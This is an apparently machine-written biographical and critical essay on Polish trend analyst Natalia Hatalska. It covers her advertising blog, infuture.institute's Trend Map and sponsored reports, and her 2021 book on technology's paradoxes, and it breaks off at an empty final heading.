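# Natalia Hatalska: Polish trend researcher and founder of infuture.institute

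## Education, corporate communications and the blog, 2000 to 2015

Natalia Hatalska is a Polish trend analyst and author who runs infuture.institute, a forecasting institute she founded in Gdańsk. She started out in public relations, became known for hatalska.com, a blog about unusual advertising, and then moved to studying how technology changes markets and society. In *Natalia Hatalska* (2026), an interview with the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, she said her career had lasted 26 years, which means it began in about 2000.

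Hatalska works in trend research, which means collecting and interpreting signs of change in technology, markets and society to judge where they lead. Researchers often sort these signs into fixed categories, and analysts at infuture.institute use STEEP (sociological, technological, economic, environmental and political factors). Strategic foresight is the study of possible futures to guide present decisions, without claiming to predict which will happen. Hatalska told Rzeczpospolita that she dislikes being called a fortune-teller, and that the point of a forecast is to show a direction while there is still time to change it. This view is reasonable, but it makes the work hard to evaluate, since forecasters can always describe a failed forecast as a warning that people heeded.

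Her first, narrower subject was ambient marketing, which places advertising where people do not expect it and relies on an idea more than a budget. Sorrentino (2020), in *How Ambient Advertising is Uniquely Placed to Make Audiences Think*, similarly describes messages set among the places and objects of everyday life instead of on marked advertising sites. In one of Hatalska's examples, a campaign about the dying-out of tuna, activists went into sushi bars and swapped the chopsticks for ones carrying information about the fish, so that the message reached the people eating it. Such stunts cost little, and Hall and Gebarowski add in *Ambient media* that a good one brings free press coverage and gets people talking about it.

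### Education and first posts

Almost everything on record about Hatalska's studies and early jobs comes from two short biographical notes. One is an English conference speaker page, Personal Democracy's *Natalia Hatalska*. The other, in Polish, follows her interview in *Mam patent na pracę* ("I have a patent on work"), a booklet from Zielona Linia, the Polish employment service's information line. The two notes match almost phrase for phrase. Both probably derive from a text she supplied, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

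According to these notes, she graduated from the University of Gdańsk and the Poznań University of Economics, and also studied at London Business School on a Joseph Conrad Scholarship. Neither note gives a subject, a degree or a year, and it is unclear whether she took a degree in London. The Polish note uses the Poznań school's old name, Akademia Ekonomiczna, which it dropped at the end of 2008, so she had probably finished there by then.

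Her first listed jobs were as public relations manager at Young Digital Planet, a Gdańsk publisher of educational software, and at NIVEA Polska, the Polish arm of the skin-care brand. Both came before 2005, but the available sources don't give their order or exact dates. From 2005 to 2009 she headed the communications department at Wirtualna Polska, a web portal with news, e-mail and other services. In *Wirtualna Polska SA*, its profile for the programmers' conference GeeCON, the company described itself as Poland's first internet portal, established in 1995, and the country's most visited site. Hatalska's biography at Personal Democracy calls it the second biggest.

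By about 2014 she was Chief Inspiration Officer at Universal McCann, a media agency that plans and buys advertising space for brands. Neither biography lists her duties there, and the Polish one describes her as "cooperating with" the agency, which could describe an outside adviser or an employee. Both credit her with originating award-winning campaigns built on non-standard advertising, but neither names a campaign or ties one to the agency. Judging from her other work at the time, she probably supplied ideas and examples of new methods to people who planned campaigns.

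### The blog and its first subject

The copyright notice on hatalska.com starts in 2008. A talk Hatalska gave in Warsaw on 5 October 2008 supports that date, because she used her closing slide to refer the audience to the site for more. The slides, *Ominąć korek i przemknąć się pod radarem* (2008) ("Bypass the traffic jam and slip under the radar"), are the fullest statement of her interests when the blog was new.

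The traffic jam in the title refers to conventional advertising. She told the audience that an advertiser had needed three advertisements to reach 80% of the American population twenty years earlier, and needed 150 by 2008. Too many companies were using the same media to reach the same people at the same time, and a consumer encountered 4,000 commercial messages a day. People responded by tuning out, rejecting television advertising most and cinema advertising least. Older people rejected advertising more often than younger people did.

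Her answer to advertising clutter was what marketers called "never-been-done-before" marketing, a loose group that included ambient, viral and guerrilla advertising. Her three rules were to act quickly and stop before people grow immune, to entertain them, and to make them take part. Such a campaign gives a person a consistent message in different places, while a conventional one repeats a message in one medium. Her clearest example was the advertisement in a public toilet. Nobody can switch it off, nothing competes with it for about sixty seconds, and no other medium separates men from women so exactly.

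To show that ambient media worked, Hatalska cited figures from a 2003 article in the trade journal Admap. Among people who encountered a campaign in both traditional and ambient media, 93% liked the product and 78% liked the campaign, compared with 81% and 64% of those who encountered it only in traditional media. She also cited a 2003 Adidas stunt in Tokyo, in which footballers on ropes played against an upright billboard. It cost $180,000 and brought publicity valued at $150 million. These figures are weak evidence for a general claim, because the slides give no sample sizes for the survey and the Adidas figure covers publicity but not sales. Hatalska acknowledged to her audience that results were unpredictable, that no standard research existed, and that it made more sense to measure a whole campaign than its unusual part. She recommended adding these methods to ordinary advertising and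 did not expect them to replace it.

Two passages in the slides already belong to trend research. In one, Hatalska remarked that what is ambient today may be mainstream tomorrow. In the other, she worked through Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point*, a popular book about why some ideas spread like epidemics. Gladwell credits a few well-connected people, a memorable message and favourable surroundings. Advertisers read the book to learn how to spread an idea, but over the following years Hatalska increasingly read it to work out which habits would be common in five years.

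### From advertising to technology and society

Several posts on the blog show Hatalska moving away from advertising. On 9 December 2011 she published an infographic on "Generation L", filed under "Internet". On 22 March 2013 she published a top ten of non-standard uses of Instagram, which extended her old subject to a new medium. By 8 January 2014 she was writing about a "Show-Off Generation", with types such as "Beauty Queens", in a post filed under "Society". The change was complete by January 2020, when her post *Mapa Trendów 2020* presented 54 trends. Nearly half were technological, and the rest were environmental, economic, social or related to communication. Advertising had only a small place among them. In the same post she wrote that what she feared most was deepfakes, convincing fake recordings made with AI.

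*TrendBook 2013*, an 83-page report that she gave away on the blog, came between the infographic and the "Show-Off Generation". To download it, readers had to let a notice appear on their own Twitter, Facebook or LinkedIn profile. She was following her own marketing advice by using word of mouth in place of a budget. The report also looked back at the previous year's forecasts, with comments from people at companies such as Shazam, the music-recognition service. This deserves some credit, since few forecasters volunteer to revisit their predictions. The report was not independent of business, however. Intel Polska was its strategic partner, and Tadeusz Żórawski, the chief executive of Universal McCann, wrote the supplement on how technology influences people's behaviour.

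Both early biographies call hatalska.com one of the most influential blogs in Poland, but neither says who judged it so or gives readership figures. Pages about her tend to repeat such praise. *Impact’21 Personalities* (2021), from the Polish political news site 300polityka, and *Natalia Hatalska*, a conference page from Infoshare, both call her "one of the most influential and recognized experts" in nearly identical sentences. By about 2014 she had been invited to sit on juries for the Polish advertising competition KTR, for Media Trendy and for Blog of the Year, and to write a column for the magazine *Sukces*. These invitations are better evidence of her standing within Polish marketing and blogging, but they don't show how far the blog reached beyond those fields.

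In 2013 she also received the Silver Carrot (Srebrna Marchewka) from Geek Girls Carrots, a network for women in technology. According to Personal Democracy, she won it for being a role model as a woman working with new technologies. Her reputation had rested on advertising stunts, and the award was a sign that people had begun to see her as a technology specialist.

### The employment-service interview

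*Mam patent na pracę*, a booklet of conversations with ten people about success at work, includes an interview with Hatalska from about this time. It appeared no earlier than 2014, since another contributor's biography mentions a book from that year. When the interviewer asked about creative ways of looking for a job, Hatalska said that a job search is an advertising campaign with a target group of one, two or perhaps three people.

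Most of her advice follows from how few people a job applicant has to persuade. Unlike a company selling soap, which knows little about any one buyer, an applicant can learn a great deal about the two or three people who will decide, then choose a message and a place to suit them. She described a candidate who listed some twenty creative directors at advertising agencies and bought Google ads to appear in searches for their names. She said about 80% of internet users look themselves up from time to time, and a director who did so would see a greeting and a suggestion to hire the candidate.

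Employers can use the method too. An Austrian agency found an accountant for twenty euros by transferring one euro to each of twenty rival agencies and putting the job offer in the payment reference, where only an attentive bookkeeper would see it. Hatalska was less enthusiastic about job-seekers who advertised themselves on large banners in the street. She thought the banners attracted the media more than employers, and she remembered one Polish case that had brought the man no result at the time. She considered controversy risky because the applicant has to live with the image afterwards. These examples are well-chosen anecdotes, and the many stunts that led nowhere are harder to collect.

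To explain who can help a job-seeker, she drew on the theory of weak ties, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in the 1970s. Close friends, or strong ties, move in the same circles as the job-seeker, so they mostly know about the same vacancies. More distant acquaintances, or weak ties, move in other circles and hear of openings that the job-seeker's friends have missed. In her account, a remote acquaintance may therefore be more useful than a relative.

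The interviewer then quoted a claim from one of Hatalska's presentations, that technology enthusiasts have the most social contacts, and asked whether everyone else therefore had worse chances. Hatalska did not go that far, but she said that knowledge of the internet and new technologies had become indispensable. She told the story of an American who gave up his home, lived under a bridge in France and kept earning a living with a laptop, a tablet and a phone. She also advised against following the crowd to Facebook and spoke in favour of Google+, which Google closed to ordinary users in 2019. In her analysis of 2013 data, Google+ had ranked third among social networks in Poland by time spent.

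In the last part of the conversation, Hatalska was asked whether technology would leave less work to do. She cited a September 2013 paper by Oxford researchers, according to which computerisation threatened 47% of present-day occupations. Her summary of the paper, *The Future of Employment* by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, is slightly off. They estimated that 47% of American jobs, not 47% of occupations, were in the high-risk category. They meant that machines could take over the work within perhaps a decade or two, and did not forecast that so many people would lose their jobs.

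She also said that self-driving cars were expected to come into general use by 2020, with an enormous effect on logistics. She did not name a source for the date or question it. The date was wrong, and even in late 2026 driverless cars are mainly a taxi service in certain cities.

She was more careful about creative and analytical work. She said such jobs were not under threat "for now", because robots could neither think analytically nor learn from their own mistakes, and that "we do not know" what would happen later. This holds up as a description of the labour market in 2014, but her reason was already too strong, since machine learning consists largely of correcting a program's errors. As of 2026, AI systems also do a good deal of analytical work.

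## The founding of infuture.institute and how it studies trends

For years Hatalska analysed trends on her own, alongside her blog and her jobs in communications and advertising. In infuture.institute's *About us*, she says she was a "shadow consultant" in that period and decided in 2015 to do the same work on a larger scale. She gives no other reason, but she probably had practical ones too, since surveys, focus groups and expert interviews are too much work for one person, and large companies may find it easier to buy research from an institute than from a blogger.

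The date rests on Hatalska's word, though nothing contradicts it. 300polityka gave the same year in 2021, but it printed the same quotation from her beside the date and named no other source, so it adds little confirmation. The institute was certainly at work by April 2017, when it commissioned a survey on the future of television. *Giga Entertainment* (Bonecka, Kulińska and Trapp, 2018) repeated the survey the following year. In the quotation, Hatalska also says she has analysed trends professionally for 15 years, so she must be counting from 2006 at the latest, two years before the blog began.

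The institute was first called infuture hatalska foresight institute. The shorter name, infuture.institute, was already its web address in 2018, but the two names overlapped for years. *Bedroom of the Future in Olivia Star* (2023), an exhibition notice from the Gdańsk office complex Olivia Centre, still used the longer name in November 2023. The institute has always given Gdańsk addresses. Despite its name, it is a private business, and its privacy notices identify the owner as a firm with Hatalska's name, the usual form for a Polish sole trader.

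Hatalska describes her staff as anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists. One of them, Aleksandra Kulińska, co-wrote the 2018 report. According to Gdynia Design Days' *Aleksandra Kulińska* (2022), she is an anthropologist who designs the institute's own trend research methods. Besides Hatalska, the 2018 report credits three writers, a research analyst, a coordinator, an editor and a graphic designer, which suggests a small team.

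Its clients come from consumer goods, pharmaceuticals, medicine and industry. infuture.institute's *Infuture Shop* offers custom reports, workshops, dedicated research and "trendhunting" trips to cities such as Copenhagen and Singapore. The institute also sells talks and counts more than 150 of them in its *Keynotes and presentations*. Its third source of income is a subscription to its Trend Map, which costs 259 zł a month or 2,549 zł a year before tax, although a basic version is free. The institute doesn't say how much it earns from each.

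### From monthly signals to the Trend Map

The Trend Map is a chart of current trends, sorted by subject and by how soon the institute expects them to matter. The staff start with signals, which are early signs of change such as a new law, a patent or a shift in what people find embarrassing. They publish these in monthly reports called *Trend Signals*. Over a year they add their own research and observations, decide which signals belong together as a trend, and place each trend on the map.

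In her January 2020 post, Hatalska sorted the 54 trends of that year's map into five categories (technological, environmental, economic, social and communication) and four maturity zones:

- new normal, for trends that already lead the market
- reactive, for trends one to five years away
- innovation, for trends five to 20 years away
- foresight, for trends 20 or more years away

Brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing were closest to the foresight zone. Hatalska expected quantum computers to speed up work in pharmaceuticals, energy and finance without replacing ordinary computers, and thought the first practical uses might come that same year. This forecast was too hopeful and didn't fit well with the technology's place near the outer edge of the map. Her assessment of "Offline Living" was sounder. She had previously treated it as a counter-trend among small groups who gave up their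 devices for a weekend or a week. By 2020 she saw it joining "Digital Wellbeing", as technology companies began offering tools for tracking screen time.

Some of the trends on the map conflicted. "AI for Humanity" and "Ethical Tech" appeared alongside "Malicious Usage of AI", which covered deepfakes. Hatalska wrote that this should surprise nobody, because modern technology both solves and creates problems. The institute later made this a principle. Its *Trend Map 2023* (2023) put "Bioage", in which humans stand above the rest of nature, beside "Symbiocene", in which they are one equal part of an ecosystem. The institute argued that the decisions of companies, governments and consumers would determine whether both trends continued or one grew at the other's expense.

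A company can read the map like a radar screen, with the leading trends in the middle. A firm that has done nothing about those is probably behind its competitors or customers. It should build the reactive zone into any strategy for the next three to five years and only monitor the innovation zone. This advice is sensible, but it only works if the institute has put each trend in the right zone, and the institute doesn't publish its rule for placing them.

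### Eighty-one trends and an index

The map changed shape several times. By 2023 the institute had replaced the subject categories with megatrends, its term for global, long-term changes that affect how the world works.

| Edition | Trends | Grouping | Time bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 54 | 5 categories | new normal, 1–5 years, 5–20 years, 20+ years |
| 2023 | 50 | 5 megatrends | new normal, 1–5 years, 5–20 years |
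| 2024 | 81 | 7 megatrends | now, 1–5 years, 5–15 years, 15+ years |

The 2024 edition of the *Trend Map* is the latest that infuture.institute offers. It comes with a set of workshop cards, to which the institute has added eight "wild cards". Foresight researchers use this term for unlikely events with large consequences.

In 2023 the institute judged a trend's strength by counting the megatrends in which it appeared. "Mental Wellbeing" came first with four and "Loneliness" second with three. The measure's weakness is that it depends on the institute's own megatrends, and a different grouping could have put another trend first.

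The 2024 map included the Trend Momentum Index, which gives each trend two values. Hype reflects how popular the trend currently is with the media or investors, and Impact reflects its real, long-term effect on organisations, society and the economy. The distinction is useful because a company can easily mistake a burst of news coverage for a lasting change. The institute suggests that a firm that wants to look innovative may still benefit from investing in a trend with a high Hype value.

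According to infuture.institute's *Trend Momentum Index*, the data include new regulations, research, patents, investments and market sizes. Some come from text mining, in which software searches large collections of documents for patterns. Others come from interviews and from Delphi studies, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Machine-learning software analyses material in Polish, English, Korean, Chinese and other languages so that the result doesn't depend only on English-language media.

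The institute names these ingredients but gives no formula or weights. It defines Hype partly by investment and also lists investments among the data for the index as a whole, so an outsider can't tell how much a large funding round raises each value. The institute recommends the index to companies as a way to compare their own knowledge with "objective analysis", but outsiders can't recalculate any of the figures.

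infuture.institute's *Trend Navigator* describes a further tool that lets paying subscribers sort the 81 trends. They choose an industry, a time band or a megatrend, and see which trends gained or lost the most Hype or Impact in the past month. One of the megatrends is "the world of AI". None of the five megatrends of 2023 named AI, so the institute raised it to a megatrend within about a year.

*Hybrid Society*, infuture.institute's entry on one of its AI-related trends, is a good example of what an entry contains. It describes people living and working alongside robots and autonomous machines, including in homes, schools and hospitals. The institute attributes the trend to rapid technical progress, the drive to cut costs and the wish for an easier life. It expects new forms of dependence between people and machines, job losses in traditional sectors, higher productivity, legal disputes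 about accountability and a greater risk of cyber attacks. The entry also lists supporting technologies and the 14 industries that the institute considers most sensitive to the trend, from mining to education. Subscribers also receive monthly examples from patents, scientific articles and the media, which software selects and the staff approve.

An entry like this is a good checklist for a company that has never thought about the subject, but it is a weak forecast. It contains no date or quantity apart from the time band, and no estimate of how likely any of the consequences is. Labelling 14 industries "most sensitive" does little to help a manager decide whether to act.

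### Reports for sponsors

The institute's commissioned reports contain more evidence than the map entries. The most relevant to work and AI is *Pracownik przyszłości* ("Employee of the Future"), published in April 2019 with Samsung as partner. Hatalska helped devise it and supervised the content. For the report, Trapp, Jaskulska and Bonecka (2019) first listed forces that might change working life, grouped under the STEEP headings. They tested the list in three focus groups with employees and ten interviews with specialists, and settled on 32 factors. They then combined selected factors into five scenarios, and in May 2018 surveyed 1,327 internet users about how likely the changes were.

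In the scenario "Jobs are for robots", machines do almost all the work and the state pays everyone a basic income. Crafts flourish, but some people can't find a purpose, so the report includes an invented job advertisement for a "meaning of life consultant". Other scenarios describe constant surveillance at work and careers that last into old age. The researchers point out that more than one scenario could come true.

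In the survey, 60% thought there was a high or very high chance that robots or AI would do a significant part of all work. Some 57% considered it highly likely that automation would expose many industries to cyber attacks, and 43% thought permanent full-time jobs would probably disappear. The researchers also showed respondents Sophia, a robot with a woman's face, and asked how they would feel about having to work with her. Of the respondents, 68% reacted negatively and 20% positively, and one woman would have preferred Sophia to look like a laptop.

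These figures measure what people expected in 2018, not what would happen. Trapp and colleagues present them as the views of Polish internet users, but they invited only people who were working, studying or looking for work. They also wrote that Oxford experts forecast that 47% of existing occupations would disappear by 2030. This is a stronger version of the mistake Hatalska had made in her employment-service interview, and it adds a deadline. But Trapp and colleagues also cited an OECD estimate that only 9% of jobs were at risk.

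The institute produced *Giga Entertainment*, from October 2018, in partnership with the cable company UPC Polska. It surveyed 1,144 internet users, repeating its April 2017 question about what people wanted from the television of the future. In 2017 the top answer, with 24%, was a television that matched programmes to the viewer's interests. A year later it was better picture and sound, with 33%. 360-degree television, which surrounds the viewer with the image, rose from seventh place to joint second, although only 18% chose it. Bonecka and colleagues took the rise as a sign of growing awareness of the technology. They also noticed that people tend to ask for whatever the media are discussing, which is a good reason not to use such surveys as forecasts.

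The institute's main report on health is *Homo medicus*, which it began at the end of 2019, before the pandemic. In the institute's summary of the findings, 37% of respondents monitored their health with mobile devices or apps, and Poles associated hospitals mainly with stress (48%) and pain (36%). The institute used these findings to argue for moving from "sickcare", which reacts to disease, to care that prevents it. The summary gives no sample size, so it is hard to tell how reliable the percentages are, and people could dislike hospitals just as much in a system that put prevention first.

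Some projects use speculative design instead of a survey. People build or draw objects from an imagined future so that others can react to them. infuture.institute's *Speculative design* includes a bedroom of the future for IKEA and a project on food with Tesco, both with the Academy of Fine Arts in Gdańsk. For another project, architecture students designed office buildings made of microplastics and others located under water or on Mars. The institute intends these projects to prompt discussion and doesn't expect anyone to build the results.

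### Directions, systems and intuition

Hatalska gave her fullest recent account of the work in a July 2026 interview in Rzeczpospolita, *Jej rad słuchają prezesi czołowych firm* ("Heads of leading companies listen to her advice"), where she rejected the label of fortune-teller. She compared her team to cartographers who fill in the white spaces on maps, and called the Trend Map a tool for diagnosing uncertainty.

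Hatalska thinks foresight shows directions but doesn't predict the future. She bases this view on systems thinking, which studies the world as a complicated whole whose parts affect each other. In her account, every system moves in some direction, but it isn't guaranteed to reach where it is heading.

She also gave intuition a very important role in her work, and complained that many company boards still prefer numbers. She describes intuition as patterns that a person has learned from experience and applies to a new situation without conscious thought. Her example was a firefighter in a burning house, who has no time to analyze data and acts on what he learned in hundreds of similar situations.

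The example supports her definition better than her use of it. A firefighter learns within minutes whether he judged a fire correctly, and he does so hundreds of times. A researcher who places a trend 15 years away has to wait 15 years to learn whether she was right, and by then the world may have changed too much for the lesson to apply. Experience can still help her notice a signal that others miss, but it is a weaker guide to when a trend will mature, which the time bands are meant to show.

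### Testing the map

The time bands also make the map testable. The institute defines a trend in the reactive zone as one that needs one to five years to become a leading trend, so every trend in that zone in January 2020 should have become one by January 2025. The 2024 edition defines "now" trends as those to which many companies are already responding. A researcher could therefore ask companies what they are doing about each trend on the old list and count how many meet that definition. The researcher would also need to look for important changes that the map had left out.

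Buyers of the 2023 edition could attempt this comparison, because the institute offered them the maps from 2018 to 2022. The institute does not appear to have published one itself, although Hatalska had reviewed the previous year's forecasts in *TrendBook 2013*. It also does not seem to have shown that trends with a high Impact value later matter more than others. Repeating the television survey tested for a change in public opinion rather than the accuracy of a forecast.

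The institute defines trends as long-term changes, yet nearly thirty of the fifty trends in the 2023 edition were new. Some of the old ones may have merged or changed names, and others may have faded. Unless the institute explains what happened to each, readers can't tell whether it was correcting its earlier list or just renaming trends.

The institute answers such criticism by saying that it never promised predictions. *Digital Co-creation and other scenarios for the future*, its study of Wrocław's technology industry with four scenarios for 2037, describes scenarios as a strategic exercise, not prophecies. The institute also insists that people can strengthen or weaken a trend. Both points are fair for scenarios, which a client can use to rehearse decisions even if none comes true. They are less convincing for a map that shows companies which trends will mature within five years. Including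 opposing trends makes it even harder to identify a wrong forecast, unless the institute also says which trend it expects to be stronger.

The whole field has this problem. The Millennium Project's *About Us* announces a UNESCO symposium in Paris in June 2023 on how to evaluate foresight, so researchers were apparently still looking for an agreed method.

Client funding clearly affects which subjects the institute studies. UPC Polska sold fast internet connections and supported a report on what fast internet would do for entertainment. The office developer Skanska worked with the institute on two reports about offices, as it announced in *What will office spaces look like in the future* (2019). The institute names these partners openly, but it doesn't explain how they and its researchers share decisions about the reports' questions and text.

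The sponsor can also influence a report's content. The report for Samsung quotes, among other specialists, a Samsung manager for mobile business products who recommends that companies move more of their work to mobile devices and suggests tablets or smartphones for factory staff. The same report praises a Samsung training programme for students. But the institute has also published some results that are unfavourable to the client, such as the finding in the UPC report that 56.5% of respondents did not know what gigabit internet would change for them. Bonecka and colleagues treated similar uncertainty about AI and virtual reality as a lack of awareness that called for more explanation and concrete examples. They gave less attention to the possibility that many people had no use for the technology.

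## The books and her turn from techno-optimism to realism

Infoshare lists three books by Hatalska, the first two only by their English titles, *Particles of Attraction* and *Far Future. The History of Tomorrow*, without years or publishers. *Particles of Attraction* is about advertising and ideas, the field where she made her name, while the title of *Far Future* suggests her later work in forecasting. The third is *Wiek paradoksów. Czy technologia nas ocali* ("The Age of Paradoxes. Will technology save us"), published by Znak in Kraków in 2021. It seems to be her latest, since Infoshare's page covers her talks up to May 2025 and lists no later book. infuture.institute's biography of her mentions only *Wiek paradoksów* and calls it a bestseller, but gives no sales figures.

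Martyna Siudak (2022) reviewed the 351-page book chapter by chapter in a Polish media studies journal, under the title *O technologii, która może przejąć nad nami kontrolę* (roughly, "On a technology that may come to rule us"). She works at the journalism institute of the University of Warmia and Mazury in Olsztyn.

In most of the paradoxes in the title, technology offers people more of something, but they end up with less. They buy time-saving devices and still lack time. They live in the most connected society in history, which Hatalska also considers the loneliest. She adds that social progress is undeniable, yet large inequalities between groups remain.

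The paradox about time has a plausible explanation. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has pointed out that an e-mail takes less time than a letter, but people write so many more e-mails that they save no time. The claim about loneliness is harder to support, because few countries have comparable survey data going back far enough to show a trend.

### The seven chapters

Hatalska begins with *Technologia jako forma życia* ("Technology as a form of life"), which describes three periods in people's relationship with technology, from a kind of adoration to an awareness of how it affects its users. She observes that high technology is never finished, since a smartphone, for example, changes with every update. She believes that technology is pushing society in a good direction, but also calls it a force with its own aims, which may differ from what people want. In her view, the big technology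 companies hardly consider the good of society, which they treat as an "algorithmised product" to make money from.

*Świat lustrzany* ("Mirror world") is about a future in which every physical object has a virtual twin. Hatalska thinks it is already hard to say where the digital world ends and the physical one begins, and expects the senses to move online too. Her example is a device for kissing at a distance, built by Adrian Cheok's team at a university in Singapore. She also argues that technology companies steer people's decisions, and cites Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used data on Facebook users in Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The scandal is good evidence that data was misused, but nobody has shown that the firm's advertising changed many votes.

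Hatalska opens *Osamotnieni w świecie nieograniczonych kontaktów* ("Lonely in a world of unlimited contacts") with memories of an expedition to Spitsbergen, which she uses to distinguish being alone from being lonely. She writes that many people, not only the old, lack close relationships, and that a lonelier society is more consumerist and more polarised because its members think less about the common good. She also cites research on falling empathy, but the best-known work on the subject only partly supports her. The American psychologist Sara Konrath and her colleagues found that empathy fell among students in the United States between 1979 and 2009, but they later found that it had risen again among young Americans since about 2008, just as smartphones were spreading.

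The same chapter covers social robots, machines built to keep people company. Hatalska worries that people turn to them for emotional needs, which she says robots will never be able to meet. "Never" is too strong, since De Freitas, Uğuralp, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. But their experiments measured short-term relief, so they don't rule out her fear that such company could replace friendships over the years.

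In *Niedoinformowani w świecie nadmiaru informacji* ("Under-informed in a world of too much information"), Hatalska writes about the pandemic. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, said it had come with an "infodemic" of false claims. Some groups deliberately mislead people to cause unrest and profit from it, and Hatalska argues that a society divided between rival theories is easier to manipulate. She expected false information to become more common and harder to recognise. The second prediction has since come true with the arrival of convincing AI-generated video.

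*Zagrożeni w świecie cyberbezpieczeństwa* ("At risk in a world of cybersecurity") describes a future network that joins physical, digital and biological systems. Hatalska's main example was Facebook-sponsored research on turning thoughts into words in real time. Facebook dropped its plan for a thought-reading headset in July 2021, the year the book came out, and turned to a wristband. But other researchers have since used brain implants to turn paralysed patients' attempts at speech into text, so she was right about the technology but chose a poor example.

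If companies can read brain activity, people may need neurorights, legal protections for their brain data and mental privacy. Hatalska reported that several countries were considering which of these rights to adopt. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity in October 2021. The chapter also covers governments that switch off the internet during protests, and satellites that could connect the 40% of the world's population who had no access.

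In *Biologiczni, ale zrodzeni z technologii* ("Biological, but born of technology"), Hatalska writes about human enhancement. She says that the biological is merging with the synthetic, and calls the resulting beings posthumans or "robo sapiens". She goes beyond in vitro fertilisation to changes that would make people resistant to certain diseases. The geneticist George Church, for instance, has listed genes that might help people live on other planets. A safe procedure based on such a list is still a long way off, since many genes affect several traits at once.

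The book ends with *Bez technologii w świecie zdominowanym przez technologie* ("Without technology in a world dominated by technology"). Hatalska thinks it is hard to predict what a new technology will do once people adopt it, and looks at philosophies that try to limit the harm. She focuses mostly on the Amish, the North American religious communities that accept some inventions and refuse others. She encourages readers to learn from them how to tell the good in technological development from the bad.

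### The review and the smartphone experiment

Siudak liked the personal material in the book. Hatalska describes using Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and other connected devices at home. She also describes a much-discussed experiment in which she gave up her smartphone, a device she had long recommended. Siudak gives no date, length or result for the experiment.

The review also praises the book's use of academic research, some of it from Hatalska's own institute, its long footnotes and its list of further reading. It contains almost no criticism. Siudak sees no reason to doubt Hatalska's account of what the technology giants want, and ends by suggesting that each copy read makes people more inclined to question the world around them. Her only evidence for this is the discussions Hatalska holds with readers online. There seems to have been no later academic review that was more critical,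 so the book's main argument has had little testing.

### Can people change where technology is going?

Hatalska writes that technology will develop regardless of what people do, and that it pursues aims of its own. This is hard to reconcile with her claims that people can change the future and that every change should start with oneself. Siudak reports both views without comparing them.

The two ideas fit together better if the first is about technology in general and the second is about the form it takes. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, argues this way in *What Technology Wants* (2010), where he too treats technology as a force with its own tendencies and admires the Amish. He thinks some inventions are almost inevitable once earlier ones exist, but that people still shape the result. For example, perhaps nobody could have prevented the social network, but people could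 have decided whether it would be funded by advertising. Hatalska later took a similar view, that a system's direction does not determine where it ends up.

Saying that technology has aims is still misleading, because the aims she complains about belong to companies, which keep people at their screens to earn money from advertising. A firm that stopped on its own would lose business to its rivals, which can make the process look like a force that nobody controls. But governments can change what is profitable, which a reader can't do by changing her own habits.

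The Cambridge Analytica case, which Hatalska uses as an example, shows how little people can protect their data by being careful. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app, but it also collected data on their friends, including those who had avoided the quiz. Facebook estimated that the firm might have obtained information on up to 87 million people.

The Amish are also an awkward model for personal choice, because each local church district agrees on a set of rules, the Ordnung, and disciplines members who break them. A district may allow a telephone in a shared booth by the road but forbid one in the house, so that calls don't interrupt family life. This is closer to regulation than to individual restraint, and it works partly because the neighbours follow the same rules.

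Education is Hatalska's main remedy, and she calls it the best guarantee of quality in every part of life. It can help people recognize disinformation. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner, Lyons and colleagues (2020) showed people in the United States and India a short list of tips for spotting false stories. Americans and highly educated Indians became better at telling false headlines from real ones, but a sample from rural India did not, and the effect weakened over time. Such teaching would therefore need repeating, and it doesn't stop companies from collecting people's data.

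Judging by Siudak's summary, the book puts less emphasis on regulation. Hatalska discusses neurorights and the organisations that monitor internet shutdowns, but in the final chapter she returns to education and personal change. Soon afterwards, the European Union chose regulation with its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling users. Users still have to choose that version themselves.

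### Filter bubbles and the 70% figure

Hatalska bases her case for awareness on the idea of the filter bubble, a narrowed view of the world that supposedly results when algorithms show people only what they already like. The American activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in 2011. In her introduction, Hatalska writes that Netflix tells people which films to watch, Spotify what music to hear, Amazon which books to order and Facebook what news to read. As each company offers people more of what they liked before, they stop noticing how varied the world is, polarisation grows, and others gain more control over what they think.

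For news, most of the evidence goes against her. Ross Arguedas, Robertson, Fletcher and colleagues reviewed the research in *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022) and found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. Studies generally find that people who use search engines and social media see slightly more varied news than those who don't, because the services show them outlets they would not have visited themselves. A minority get their news from only one political side, mostly by choice. Ross Arguedas and colleagues put this group at about 6 to 8% of the British public.

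A later review by Hartmann, Wang, Pohlmann and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, reached a less settled conclusion. It compared 129 studies and found that whether researchers find echo chambers depends heavily on their method. Researchers who map who interacts with whom on a platform often find closed groups, while those who look at everything a person reads and watches tend not to. The two methods measure different things, since a person who interacts only with allies on one platform may still see the evening news.

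The link to polarisation is also weak. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the more than 23,000 American users in their experiment. After three months around the 2020 election, they found no measurable change in political attitudes. Three months is short compared with years of use, but if the bubble were as powerful as Hatalska suggests, some effect should probably have appeared.

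The evidence supports her better on music. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson et al., 2020) found that listening driven by recommendations was less varied than listening people chose themselves. Users who broadened their taste over time did so by relying less on the algorithm. By grouping Spotify with Facebook, Hatalska extended a reasonable point about entertainment to political news, where it matters more but the evidence for it is weaker.

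In a 2021 interview with Newsweek Polska, which Siudak quotes, she went further, saying that as many as 70% of people don't know they live in closed bubbles. Siudak doesn't trace the figure to a study. The figure also combines two claims, that people live in bubbles and that most of them don't know it. A survey could test only whether people know that software selects what they see. A high figure is plausible for that narrower question. In *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]"*, Eslami et al. (2015) found that 25 of 40 Facebook users didn't know an algorithm filtered their news feed. Forty people are too few for a general estimate, and public awareness has probably grown since. The 70% figure is therefore poor evidence for her claim.

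### The phone and the rowan tree

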